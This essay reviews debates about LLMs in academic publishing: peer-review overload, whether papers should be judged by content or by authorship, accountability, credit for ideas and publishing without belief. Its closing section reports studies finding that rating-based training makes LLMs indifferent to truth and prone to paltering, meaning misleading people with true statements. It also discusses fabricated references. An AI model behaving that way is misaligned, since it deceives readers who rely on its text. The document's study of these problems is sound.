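For journals, ignoring a paper corresponds to desk rejection, and trusting it corresponds to accepting it with little or no review. Kuhle cites an experiment in which 23% of referees recommended rejecting a paper when only its Nobel laureate co-author was named, and 65% did when only its junior co-author was named. Referees evidently already use reputation as a shortcut. The model treats reputations as fixed, so it probably understates how bad the outcome would be, because authors whom nobody checks have less reason to stay careful.

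Readers could instead ask an AI to summarise the literature. Kuhle considers a yes-or-no question on which careful papers are right 80% of the time and independent of one another, while all AI-written papers repeat one AI's answer. When that answer is wrong, a summary that reports the majority view is correct only if AI-written papers make up less than 37.5% of the total. If an AI also referees the papers and accepts only half of those that contradict its answer, the limit falls to about 17%. These percentages are only illustrations, because a good summary would weigh arguments instead of counting papers, and few questions in the humanities have a majority answer that anyone would want to rely on. The underlying worry is still sound, because a thousand papers with the same source of error are little better than one.

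### Referees and the feedback loop

Bergstrom and Gross (2026), in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, start from the fact that authors also judge their own papers. Submitting to a top journal takes effort and delays publication elsewhere, so people with weak papers mostly don't try. This self-screening saves referees a lot of work.

In their model, an author submits when the chance of acceptance times the value of publication exceeds the work of submitting. If publication in the top journal is worth ten weeks of work to an author and submitting takes two, the author needs more than a 20% chance. If an LLM reduces the work to one week, the threshold falls to 10%, and more people with weaker papers submit. Editors must then ask more of their best referees or turn to less suitable ones, and either way the reviews become less accurate. Less accurate reviews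 give weak papers a better chance of acceptance, so still more of their authors submit, which overloads the referees further.

Having several journals strengthens the loop. Authors can send a rejected paper to another journal, where new referees start over, and when reviews are unreliable they learn little from a rejection about whether to give up. Desk rejection helps a journal that has its own referees. But when journals share referees, part of the burden of each review falls on the other journals, so they all desk-reject too few papers.

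Kuhle reads the model as showing that peer review could collapse, but Bergstrom and Gross are more cautious. In the preprint version, *Will anyone review this paper?* (2025), they say that complete unravelling, in which every author submits every manuscript, is unlikely under reasonable settings. They also find that less accurate reviewing clearly hurts authors and referees but has an ambiguous effect on the quality of what readers get. In one of their examples, adding journals increases the load on referees but also improves the papers that get published.

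In their model, the wait is part of the burden of submitting. LLMs don't shorten the wait, so they reduce this burden by less than they reduce writing time. But they hold the number and quality of manuscripts fixed in the model. If Duede and colleagues are right, LLMs will also create extra, less developed manuscripts, giving referees more to read and more to criticise.

*The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim 2026) collects figures showing that submissions are rising and referees are getting harder to find. Submissions to Elsevier rose from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025, and those to arXiv grew by 14%. In one large submission system, referees accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024. The shortage began earlier, however. At six journals in ecology and evolution, the share of invitations that led to a review fell from 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015.

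Achim also gives a different reason why making papers easier to produce could do harm. Editors can't see quality directly, so they partly infer it from a project's scope, which weaker researchers used to find hard to imitate. As papers become easier to produce, scope becomes easier to imitate. An editor can then demand larger projects, which take longer to review, or stop distinguishing between authors, which uses referees' time on weaker work. Either way, referees get less out of reviewing and offer fewer hours. Beyond some point, making papers even easier to produce no longer increases verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. This reduction would never happen if editors could observe quality, so the harm in this account comes more from hidden quality than from the number of papers.

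### What a defender of LLMs would reject

The best reply to this view is probably that LLMs speed up optional development as much as anything else. A robustness check that used to take an economist a week may now take an afternoon. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, describe an experiment in which AI agents produced 936 studies. These studies scored higher than recent human preprints on experimental rigour in blinded comparisons, but lower on novelty and significance. Greater rigour is much of the benefit of optional development, so the assumption that LLMs mainly save time on chores already looks doubtful in computational fields. It is more plausible where further development means another season of fieldwork or another month in an archive.

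The defender could also deny that saved time goes into new projects. Duede and colleagues treat time as the only scarce resource, but a laboratory may have money for only two experiments a year, and a person may have only one good idea. Someone without another project has no reason to abandon the current one early. People may also use the saved time to work less. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of workers, found practically no correlation (0.008) between the time people saved with generative AI and the change in their output. But researchers, unlike most employees, build a career by producing more of their own work. Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025), in *GenAI-Assisted Writing and Academic Performance*, estimate that social scientists whose writing showed signs of LLM use published 72% more in 2025 than comparable colleagues, while the average rank of the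 journals they published in rose by about 1%. This looks more like extra papers than better ones, although journal rank is a poor measure of thoroughness.

Critics of LLMs also object that the model assumes overly favorable incentives, since its researchers gain exactly as much as their papers are worth to scholarship. If committees count papers instead, researchers have a stronger reason to stop work on each paper early. Bichler and Gopal study what happens when referees give some credit for polish. As polish takes less effort, a review process that used to encourage substantive work can start to discourage it, even if referees judge papers the same way as before.

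Duede and colleagues also assume that institutions stay fixed, which they defend only for the short run, and journals have already begun to respond. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, notes that *The Accounting Review* now limits each author to eight new submissions in two years. Quotas and fees give authors a reason to develop each paper more thoroughly. In the worked case, charging the author 0.22 per paper, a little over a quarter of what a paper was originally worth, would bring thoroughness back to 78%. But Bergstrom and Gross warn that fees tend to favor authors whose institutions can pay.

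Finally, a defender would say AI can also do the checking. The cutoffs in Kuhle's model depend on the effort of writing relative to the time checking takes. If checking gets easier faster than writing does, readers go back to checking established authors and start reading unknown ones again. But in the model in Hakobyan (2026), *Buying the Right to Monitor*, AI assistance brings in more referees but lowers their average effort, as some accept only because an AI can write the report. *The Value of Peer Review and the Reward to Reputation* (2026), which allows for both a surge in AI-written papers and better AI-assisted review, treats the net effect of any particular tool as an empirical question.

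### Predictions that could be tested

Clinical trials and preregistered experiments leave a public record when they begin, so researchers could measure what share are published. Duede and colleagues' model predicts that this share will rise where LLMs mainly speed up writing and fall where they mainly speed up discovery. Thoroughness is harder to measure. Counting follow-up experiments per paper would work in some laboratory sciences, but counting statistical checks would not, because an LLM can add many unnecessary ones.

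If Bergstrom and Gross are right, referees of the same paper should agree less as submissions rise, and more of the papers submitted to a journal should already have been rejected elsewhere. Journals that pay for enough good referees should mostly avoid both effects.

Kuhle's model predicts that desk rejections of unknown authors will increase and that citations will follow an author's earlier reputation more closely. It predicts the reverse where checking becomes easier fast enough. Bichler and Gopal used the proof-checking language Lean to verify parts of their own algebra, but nobody can check a historian's reading of an unscanned letter that way. Unknown authors may therefore find it easier to get their papers read carefully in mathematics and harder in history.

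## The view that papers should be judged by content, whoever or whatever wrote them

Metcalf worries about what large numbers of LLM-assisted papers would do to a literature, as do Duede and colleagues. Neither argument is a reason to think less of an individual paper because an LLM wrote it. Some scholars think LLM authorship should never count against a paper. They think editors and referees should ask whether a paper is sound, original and well argued, and ignore how its sentences were produced.

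Hadsell, Eva and Huitt give the fullest defence of this view in *Publishing robots*, which the philosophy journal *Inquiry* published online in February 2025. (A draft is on PhilArchive, a public archive of philosophy papers.) They argue that if AI can write an excellent philosophy paper, journals should strongly consider publishing it. By "excellent" they mean original, well written, timely, compelling and insightful. A few journals could still take only human work, much as some take only undergraduates' work.

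This leaves open whether LLMs can write such papers, and Hadsell and colleagues doubted that AI would soon produce publishable full-length ones. Eighteen months later, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article written mostly by Anthropic's Claude. Its named author, the philosopher Simon Goldstein, supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments and corrected errors, according to the introduction to his contribution in *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*. The editor called this an experiment, so publication doesn't establish that the article was excellent. Daily Nous' *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest* reports that two philosophers in Singapore have since launched a contest for mainly AI-generated essays, judged by philosophers.

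### What journals are for

Hadsell and colleagues take the purpose of a journal to be spreading excellent work. They imagine that Bob wakes up to find he has written a brilliant paper in his sleep. He submits it with a letter explaining what happened, and the referees and editors all accept it before reading the letter. Hadsell and colleagues expect most people to say that the journal should still publish it, and to say the same if Bob had produced the paper by throwing his laptop down the stairs.

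Journals also help universities decide whom to hire, and a sleepwriter's publications would mislead a hiring committee. Hadsell and colleagues reply that this is the committee's problem. Editors don't reject a brilliant term paper just because publishing it would transform an undergraduate's career. They add that people would still want something like journals even if nobody needed a job.

That last case shows that journals would have a purpose without careers, but it doesn't show that careers are unimportant to what journals do now. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* came to the opposite conclusion within weeks of its experiment and decided to prohibit AI-authored content. Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* quotes the reasoning that new knowledge has many other outlets, but there are few ways to identify talented researchers. This is a good reply,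 because Bob could post his paper online. A defender of judging papers by content would have to say that the journal's selection is useful to readers, who can't go through everything online.

Others disagree about what philosophy is for. Goldstein says his aim is to discover new and important truths (quoted in Linacre 2026, *Philosophically speaking*), and he thinks that using AI well produces more of them. *BJPS AI Policy* (2026), from the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, instead treats philosophy as something people do for people, with understanding as the goal. On this account, a machine-written paper could still help its readers understand something, but it would lack a person who came to understand something by writing it.

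The sleepwriting case is also too easy because we are told that the paper is excellent. Real editors have only the manuscript and a few fallible reports to judge by. Bob also wrote just one paper, while an LLM can produce thousands.

### A human sponsor

Hadsell and colleagues propose a Sponsorship Model to manage the number of AI-written submissions. At least one person would have to read an AI-written manuscript, check its citations and vouch for it before a journal considers it. They also want a limit on such submissions. For example, each philosopher could sponsor at most one a year, or give up submitting their own work to a journal for a year after sponsoring a paper there.

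The sponsor is also their main answer to the objection that an LLM can't take responsibility for a paper. If the paper turns out to be bad, readers can blame the sponsor and, to a lesser extent, the editors. They add that journals already publish authors whom nobody can hold to account, since editors don't withdraw an accepted paper when the philosopher who wrote it dies. But that philosopher vouched for the paper while alive, so the case doesn't show that a paper needs no one to check it. A post on the blog Practical Ethics (2024) makes the better point that human researchers on a large collaborative study often can't assess one another's analyses either.

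Another objection is that LLMs are indifferent to the truth and produce what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit. Hadsell and colleagues reply with the example of Edmund Gettier's famous short paper on the definition of knowledge. They argue that even if Gettier had written it only to get tenure and hadn't cared whether it was right, epistemology would have been worse off without it. They add that editors don't ask authors why they wrote a paper.

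Hadsell and colleagues think AI is unlikely to displace humans from the journals, but deny that it would be a disaster if it did. They say philosophers could still teach, talk and write for pleasure, and universities would have to reward something other than publication. They also point out that chess has flourished since computers overtook the best players. That is encouraging about people's motivation to do philosophy, but less reassuring about their jobs, because chess players compete for prizes that aren't open to computers, while Hadsell and colleagues would let AI compete with people for journal places.

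### Editors, dictionaries and style guides

Daniel Kodsi, who edits *The Philosophers' Magazine*, thinks that drafting with an LLM is less new than critics suppose. He compares it to using a dictionary, following a style guide or working with an editor, according to Inframethodology's *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* (2026). Writers have always had such help, and nobody thinks it invalidates their work. For Kodsi, academic writing exists to circulate claims and arguments, and "What matters is the research, not the researcher."

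The comparison between help from an LLM and help from a person works well for polishing. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, one reader noted that graduate students get a lot of help from their advisers, thank them in general terms, and don't put each suggested rewording in quotation marks. The journal *Ethics* is much stricter about LLMs. According to Daily Nous' *Ethics Announces AI Policy*, the journal considers it plagiarism to present an LLM's sentences, or a list of objections it came up with, as one's own.

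But Kodsi's comparison with human help also limits how writers may use LLMs. The philosopher Kyle van Oosterum proposes that, other things equal, a writer may ask an LLM to do whatever they could acceptably ask a person to do. Weinberg (2026) explains in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?* that this permits transcription, criticism, suggested cuts and a final fact-check. It rules out having an LLM write the article without saying so, because a person who did that much would be a ghostwriter.

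Inframethodology objects that scholars publish mainly to expose their results to correction, and that writing their own paragraphs prepares them to be corrected. Someone who has worked out how their claims support one another can give up one without abandoning the rest. Kodsi could reply that critics can correct a text whoever wrote it, which is true but doesn't address what the scholar learns from writing.

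In the Times Higher Education essay *the human struggle can no longer be the point of research*, Richardson (2026) accepts that new researchers need to wrestle with the literature and sometimes fail. But Richardson thinks that once they have the abilities this develops, the effort adds nothing to the value of a finding that is sound, well grounded and accurately cited. Richardson compares this to medicine, where no patient rejects a cancer diagnosis because software helped to read the scan. Richardson, who teaches at Stockholm Business School, also suspects that academics who defend struggle are partly protecting their own institutions.

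They may be, but someone who wants to judge papers regardless of their origin should presumably judge rules that way too. Richardson's examples are also weak. As one reader commented, Richardson discusses medical imaging and protein structures, which rely on specialised systems, and offers no case of an LLM producing new knowledge in the humanities or social sciences. Another reader, who works in genomics, said that researchers in that field are debating whether a better prediction is worth much if it brings no understanding.

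Gartenberg and colleagues found that *Organization Science* rejected manuscripts with a lot of AI text more often than others, which seems to favour judging papers by the tool used to write them. Thiel (2026), in *In defense of more and better AI*, a reply from EDHEC Business School, shares their concern about overloaded referees but points to one of their footnotes. The effect of AI use on rejection disappeared when they compared manuscripts by the same author. Thiel concludes that what matters is who uses AI heavily. She also objects to measuring writing quality with a readability formula that rewards short sentences and common words, because a difficult text may contain a very good argument.

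The footnote weakens the claim that LLMs make a given author's papers worse, though authors who submitted both kinds of manuscript may be unusual. An editor could still use a detector score to guess which papers are weak, because the score will predict quality to some extent if careless authors use LLMs more. The objection to doing so is that it's unfair to penalize a careful author who used an LLM for the carelessness of others.

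### Writing in a second language

People who disagree about what journals are for can still accept the argument from fairness to researchers who write in a second language. A chemist in Belgrade may have excellent results and still spend weeks on English prose that a colleague in Boston could write in days. A journal that lets researchers hire a human editor but forbids them to use an LLM for the same corrections favours those who can afford the editor.

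Vučković (2025), in *In Defence of LLM-Based Tools in Scientific Writing*, argues that restrictive policies deny useful help to people writing in a second language, and that enforcement harms these writers most. Detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language often use simpler sentences and more common words. In one study that Vučković cites, detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by Chinese students and almost none by American students. In another, accuracy on human-written text fell from 96% to 79% when the text had gone through Google Translate. If every error was a false accusation, the rate of such accusations rose from 4% to 21%.

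Those tests used early detectors. Pangram now wrongly flags very little human writing, so there is less reason to worry about authors who wrote every word themselves. Translation remains a concern because a flag still doesn't show whether an LLM came up with the ideas or only translated or polished the author's draft.

LLMs don't remove the disadvantage non-native English speakers face. Vučković notes that they work less well in languages with little online text, and in one test the search engine Perplexity failed to answer 86% of prompts in Russian. Thiel adds that good English may not be enough if referees expect a particular way of building an argument. She notes that at *Organization Science*, papers whose authors were all non-native speakers were desk-rejected more often, regardless of their AI score.

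Vučković's position is more moderate than Hadsell and colleagues'. She borrows a distinction between communication goals, which an author may hand to an LLM, and innovation goals, which remain the author's responsibility. On her account, using an LLM to come up with the new idea would be misconduct. Fairness is therefore a reason to allow translation and polishing, but not to publish a paper whose idea came from an LLM. The two positions are closer in practice, because an editor who can't tell translated arguments from generated ones can't ban generated arguments without penalising some translated ones.

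### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics provides the best evidence that machine-written work can be reliable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* how Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s, in November 2026. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the proofs establish that no comparably efficient method using only additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

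Both proofs come with Lean versions, so a computer can check that each step follows from earlier ones and accepted axioms. Nobody has to trust the LLM, or ask whether it cared about the truth, because a faulty step would fail the check. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by VP ≠ VNP. The check also doesn't cover what a paper says in ordinary prose to explain the proof or why it is important.

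A result from October 2026 shows a different way for machine-written mathematics to become reliable. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether a list of *n* numbers contains three that add up to zero. Known methods took about *n*² steps, and the 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could do substantially better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted the hypothesis with a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. For a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the steps if all else is equal, so it has little practical use. But researchers had used the hypothesis to argue that many other problems were hard, and they can no longer rely on it.

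According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) followed within the month. This is good evidence that an LLM can find an important idea and that experts can understand it and build on it, but weaker evidence about text that an LLM writes and nobody reworks.

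Mathematicians can verify a proof without understanding it. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, lists ten more open problems that an internal OpenAI model solved. One had been a favourite of Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version in 2016. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the new proof is correct, partly because there is reportedly a Lean version, but expects to need time to digest it. He found the document describing the model's reasoning interesting but opaque. The proof is already enough for a literature meant to record what is true, but much of the work remains if the literature is meant to help people understand.

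These are also successes that companies chose to announce, so they don't show how often LLMs produce bad proofs. This selection doesn't cast doubt on a theorem with a Lean proof, but it makes the successes poor evidence that an LLM's unchecked text is reliable.

### When nobody can run the check

How much authorship matters depends on how good the check is. Suppose that 60% of the papers from one source are sound and 20% of those from another, and that referees accept 80% of sound papers and 20% of unsound ones. If *p* is the share that was sound to begin with, the sound share of accepted papers is

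0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)).

This gives 86% for the first source and 50% for the second. Papers from both sources have passed the same review, but a reader has good reason to trust those from the first more. If referees accepted 95% of sound papers and 5% of unsound ones, the figures would be 97% and 83%. With a perfect check, both would be 100%, and knowing the source would no longer help the reader judge soundness.

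These numbers are invented, and if LLMs became more careful than people, the same reasoning would favour machine-written papers. But they show why Schwitzgebel's argument that expert authorship is evidence of quality has force in philosophy and almost none for a theorem checked in Lean. They also cast doubt on a reply in *Publishing robots*, where Hadsell and colleagues say that when a notoriously bad philosopher gets a paper into a top journal, the author's reputation is irrelevant. That would be true if referees never made mistakes, but they do, so a second look at the paper seems sensible.

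Defenders have a fairly good answer for ethics. Hadsell and colleagues point out that a philosophy paper is supposed to contain the support for its own conclusion, so readers can assess the argument without relying on the author's word. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes Pensatura, an AI system that Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building, which is meant to make this easier. It records the premises of each argument, how they are meant to support the conclusion, and the objections to them. It uses Lean to check arguments that have a formal version.

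Lean can confirm that if all deception is wrong and placebos are deception, then placebos are wrong, but it can't settle whether all deception is wrong, which is what the ethicists disagree about. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* accepts that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable, but still estimates a chance of about 60% that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Even then, readers would need some way to recognise that it had found them. Ethics papers also contain references, and thinking about a paper's argument won't reveal problems with those. The Prindle Post (2026), for example, discusses an article in *Bioethics* that criticises the references of a paper the *Journal of Medical Ethics* had already published.

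History papers are harder to judge by content alone. A reader can judge whether a historian's interpretation fits the letters that the paper quotes, but not whether those letters are typical of the archive, or whether the historian left out one that doesn't fit. Scanning the archive would help, and LLMs could then make checking much less work. Where that hasn't happened, defenders of the view rely on a person to vouch for the paper. Hadsell and colleagues rely on their sponsor, and Richardson expects researchers to validate the result and stake their reputations on it. This is a reasonable answer, but it means that readers are no longer judging the content alone.

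Papers based on fieldwork give referees the least to check. Suppose an anthropologist spends a year in a village and has an LLM turn the notes into a paper. Someone else has an LLM invent the village, the interviews and the notes, and happens to produce an identical paper. The first paper may be valuable and the second is a fraud, but no referee could tell from the text which was which.

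## The view that scholarship needs an author who means it and answers for it

The invented fieldwork is a fraud because the village doesn't exist. An ethics paper may contain no such evidence to invent, so it is a better test of whether authors matter. Suppose Ruth, a philosopher, spends a year on a paper about people who sign a refusal of life-saving treatment and later develop dementia. She concludes that hospitals should respect the refusal even if the patient now seems happy. Paul asks an LLM for a publishable ethics paper and, by coincidence, gets Ruth's paper word for word. He submits it without reading it.

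Anyone who judges papers purely by content has to treat these two alike. Many scholars would object to Paul's for four reasons that people often fail to distinguish. No expert chose its words, so readers have less evidence that it deserves their time. Nobody can explain or correct it. Its ideas may come from someone who gets no credit. And nobody believes it, or even cares whether it is true. These problems have different remedies. If Paul spent a month studying the paper, he could probably explain and correct it, and he might come to believe it, but the ideas still wouldn't be his.

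### Expert authorship as evidence

In July 2026, Schwitzgebel argued, in a passage Daily Nous quotes at length, that few readers have the time and expertise to check every step of a paper even slightly outside their specialty. They therefore also need evidence about the quality of its evidence, and an expert's authorship provides some. Schwitzgebel thinks experts' wording reflects sensitivities they may not be aware of. Approving an LLM's text afterwards isn't equivalent, because it is easy to leave an approximate word in place once it is on the page. If Ruth writes that a patient "accepts" treatment where she could have written "wants", a reader can reasonably look for a reason, but there may be no reason for the same choice in Paul's paper.

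One commenter had always assumed that a hard passage would make sense if they worked at it, but with text from Claude they no longer knew whether it would.

Schwitzgebel says his argument holds even for identical texts, which is true for a reader who sees only one of them. But once a reader knows that the texts match, Ruth's expertise is as good a reason to read Paul's copy as to read hers. Paul's paper therefore lacks a signal of quality, but it may be as good as Ruth's.

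Dale Miller, another commenter, pointed out that publication is also a signal, and a stronger one. If *Ethics* has published a paper, it hardly matters to a reader whether a human wrote it. Schwitzgebel himself says that providing such signals is a growing part of what journals do. In the earlier example with two sources of papers, approval by a second, equally good and independent set of referees would raise the chance that a paper is sound from 86% to 96% for the better source and from 50% to 80% for the worse one. The source therefore matters less as review gets more thorough.

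A logician replied that published papers vary greatly in quality, even in top journals, and that authors have usually thought about the topic far more than their referees. Miller agreed about authors with a good reputation, but saw little reason to prefer a paper by an unknown human to one by an AI. That seems a reasonable conclusion about published work. Editors' situation is different because they have to decide before anyone has certified the paper, but they can't easily tell who wrote it. Eli Alshanetsky warned in the same discussion that a rule requiring human authorship would rely on pledges and guesswork, which would favour people whose word editors already trust.

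The value of this evidence also depends on how good LLMs are. Kenny Easwaran relayed a conversation with someone at OpenAI who had generated about 1,000 mathematics papers in a few weeks. Several dozen seemed to contain correct proofs of open problems that people cared about, but only about ten were worth reading. At that rate, knowing that a paper came from that batch is a good reason to skip it. Such judgments can quickly become outdated. Another commenter said that a computer's purported proof of the Riemann hypothesis was still not worth reading, though it might be in a few years. A few months later, Levent Alpöge announced a proof found with the help of AI, in a note that Sloan (2026) admired in *The human voice* for being so clearly human.

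### Someone who can answer for the paper

Suppose a nurse writes to both Ruth and Paul about a patient who signed a refusal of treatment at 50 and now, at 80, begs for antibiotics. Ruth can say whether she considered such cases and either defend or amend her conclusion, but Paul would have to read his paper before he could answer.

Habgood-Coote's *What's the Point of Authors?* splits authorship into four roles, and lists about forty of its own contributors but only one spokesperson. Basu, in *Against Publishing Without Belief*, explains that contributors help with the work, the writer writes it up, the spokesperson handles criticism and any retraction, and the guarantor vouches that everything in the paper is true. Ruth fills all four roles. The LLM wrote Paul's paper and can generate replies to critics, but it has no reputation to lose and nobody can hold it accountable for what it says.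 Paul would therefore have to be the spokesperson and guarantor, and he isn't in a position to be either.

None of this shows that the person who answers for a paper must also have written it. Goldstein, whose article in *Philosophy & Public Affairs* was written largely by Claude, compares his part to "the way a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student". A commenter on Daily Nous wanted the only rule to be that authors answer for their work and its flaws. Human co-authors already answer for text they didn't write. A definition from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, quoted in *Authorship*, requires authors to take responsibility for at least one part of the work and to know who is responsible for each other part.

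One reply draws on Inframethodology's point that criticism should correct the researcher's methods as well as the paper. If Ruth's mistake came from a confused idea of consent, a good critic may improve everything she writes afterwards, whereas correcting Paul's paper would do little for his next one. This problem is much smaller for someone who directs an LLM closely and checks its arguments. Lack of accountability is therefore a decisive objection to submitting a paper unread, but a weak objection to a machine-written paper that its named author understands thoroughly.

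### False references in an ethics commentary

In August 2025, the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a commentary in which Alexis Demas argued that sports events like the Enhanced Games, which permit performance-enhancing drugs, undermine ethical and health standards. Gibson (2026), in *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, recounts how Ognjen Arandjelović responded in *Bioethics* in March 2026. Arandjelović made the ordinary academic criticisms that the reasoning was weak and the claims exaggerated, but he also reported that some references were fabricated and others didn't support the claims they accompanied.

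Arandjelović saw these as clear signs of AI involvement, but that was an inference from the references. Gibson reports no admission by Demas and no finding by the journal, so AI use has not been established. The suspicion is reasonable, since LLMs are known for inventing references, but long before LLMs, authors were misdescribing sources and citing ones they hadn't read.

Arandjelović worries more generally that "ethics language can launder factual unreliability". A commentary that condemns doping appeals to values most readers share, and its conclusion can seem to follow from those values alone. Readers then have little reason to look up the studies that are supposed to show how much harm the drugs do. Similarly, if Ruth's paper cited a nonexistent study of how often people with dementia change their minds about treatment, a reader convinced by its argument about autonomy might never notice.

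The case doesn't clearly support relying on accountability over judging papers by content. The commentary had a named author, and Arandjelović complains that referees, editors and readers all seem to have missed the problem. Udo Schuklenk claimed in an editorial in *Bioethics* that the journal's automated reference check would have stopped the manuscript before peer review. If so, checking the text would have worked better than trusting the author. But checking that a cited work exists doesn't show whether it supports the claim, and an author who has read the work should be able to say at once whether it does.

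### Credit for ideas nobody traced

In *The Provenance Problem*, Earp, Yuan and colleagues (2025) imagine authors who accept a paragraph from ChatGPT that closely follows an obscure 1975 paper by Smith. The authors have never heard of Smith, and the LLM may be unable to trace the idea to her. Suppose that Smith's paper also contains the central argument of Ruth's and Paul's papers. Ruth worked the argument out independently, while Paul got it from an LLM that had learned it from Smith's paper during training. Neither paper cites Smith, but she has a complaint about Paul's that she doesn't have about Ruth's, because only Paul's owes anything to her work.

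Earp and colleagues distinguish the wrong of Paul getting credit he didn't earn from the wrong of Smith losing credit she earned. Paul could fix the first by disclosing that an LLM wrote everything, but Smith would still go uncredited. The missing attribution may also hurt readers. If García found an error in Smith's argument in 1978 and Müller repaired it in 1981, readers who don't know the argument is Smith's may have to rediscover both the error and the repair. But Ruth's readers have the same problem, so this is a reason to search the literature carefully whether or not an LLM does the writing.

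The credit argument seems most needed for obscure work, but that is where it is hardest to apply. Earp and colleagues accept that a text's influence on an LLM varies with its prominence. The Bible appears so often in the training data that an LLM can probably quote it verbatim, and a well-known paper in a small field probably contributes to output that resembles it. A single obscure article has a far weaker link to any particular output. The LLM might have produced the same argument even if Smith had never written hers, in which case she would have no more reason to complain about Paul than about Ruth.

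People also pass on ideas whose source they have forgotten. A senior colleague who read Smith decades ago might suggest her argument to Ruth without realising where it came from. Earp and colleagues reply that LLMs could make such cases much more common. They add that Ruth could share the blame with her colleague, whereas nobody can sensibly blame an LLM, so part of the responsibility disappears while Smith's loss remains. They are right about blame, but Smith would probably care more about being cited. They also suggest that authors search for earlier work resembling what an LLM gives them, which would help her more than assigning blame. The same search would help her just as much when the idea came from Ruth's colleague.

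### Publishing views one doesn't hold

Ruth's paper takes a stand on what doctors should do to people who can no longer speak for themselves. She thinks the question matters and would defend her answer to a patient's family, while Paul has no opinion on it. Many people think this lack of moral seriousness is the worst thing about his paper.

But philosophers already publish views they don't hold, and some think they are entitled to. In "Publishing without belief" (2019), Alexandra Plakias described three authors and argued that none had done anything wrong as a philosopher. One hoaxes a journal to expose its low standards. Another thinks a theory is false but answers some objections to it and presents the paper as a defence. A third, a recent graduate, increasingly doubts the evidence behind an argument but publishes it anyway.

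Plakias also argues, in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, that requiring authors to believe what they publish would reward overconfidence. Her example is Rayna, a conscientious but insecure philosopher who publishes a dissertation chapter at her adviser's suggestion. Critical replies further weaken her confidence, but she keeps defending the chapter because her job depends on it. Its argument is in fact correct. Critics say that doubtful authors should make weaker claims. Plakias replies that this doesn't help people who distrust their own judgment, since they will also distrust their judgment of how much to hedge.

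As a compromise, Will Fleisher proposed that authors may promote debate by arguing for a position they don't believe, but must believe what they offer as evidence. Ruth could then defend her conclusion while doubting it, but could not misreport a court ruling. Plakias objects that a student can take a sentence as evidence while an expert takes the same sentence as an invitation to argue.

Sarıhan (2022), in *Problems with Publishing Philosophical Claims We Don’t Believe*, makes what is probably the best case against hidden disbelief. Authors who doubt their own conclusion usually have a reason, and if the reason bears on the conclusion, hiding it withholds evidence from readers. Sarıhan imagines a philosopher who thinks torture is always wrong but finds a flaw in one popular objection to it. She publishes "A Defence of Interrogation by Torture" and leaves out the better objections, because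 including them would make the paper harder to publish. The paper becomes influential, and younger philosophers warm to torture partly because of what she left out. Sarıhan does allow silence about doubts that have nothing to do with the particular claim, such as a general view that nobody should be confident about philosophy. (In a footnote, Sarıhan admits to some doubts about the article's own claims and declines to reveal them.)

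Neither side of this debate helps Paul much. Plakias still thinks that authors shouldn't publish what they know to be false or imply that they have read things they haven't. She also now accepts that hoaxing is wrong, because hoaxers aren't aiming at truth and so aren't doing research. Paul is in roughly the same position. Sarıhan's main objection fits Paul less well, because he has no doubts to hide. He is more like another of Sarıhan's examples, a philosopher facing a deadline who avoids thinking of objections to an argument about who should get scarce intensive-care beds.

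It therefore seems reasonable to ask an author for some kind of commitment, but too much to ask for belief. Basu defends belief or any other attitude with commitment at its core, and suggests that authors with doubts could say they are contributing an argument without guaranteeing it. Rayna can be morally serious despite having little confidence in her argument, because she took the question seriously, did the work and answers her critics.

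Someone who judges papers by content could still say that this seriousness belongs to Ruth and not to her text, since a doctor who reads either copy learns the same reasons. That is hard to deny for a single paper, but less convincing for a whole literature. A hospital ethics committee that finds thirty papers in favour of respecting such refusals will normally assume that about thirty people thought about the question and reached that conclusion. If most of the papers came from people like Paul, the committee can infer very little from the number.

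### Is LLM text bullshit?

Frankfurt's bullshitter, unlike a liar, does not care whether what he says is true. Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied Frankfurt's idea to LLMs in their 2024 article "ChatGPT is bullshit". They distinguished soft bullshit, which only requires indifference to truth, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing. They thought ChatGPT's output was at least soft bullshit, because its designers built it to produce convincing text and not to track the truth.

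Later work has looked for the cause in how developers train LLMs. In one common method, people rate a model's answers, and developers then adjust the model to produce answers that people would rate highly. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that this rewards fluency, helpfulness and tone but never truth. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured indifference to truth and found that such training was associated with greater indifference and with more frequent and more harmful paltering (misleading people with true statements). For example, an LLM might write that courts have upheld refusals like those in Ruth's paper but omit that none of the patients in the court cases had later asked for treatment.

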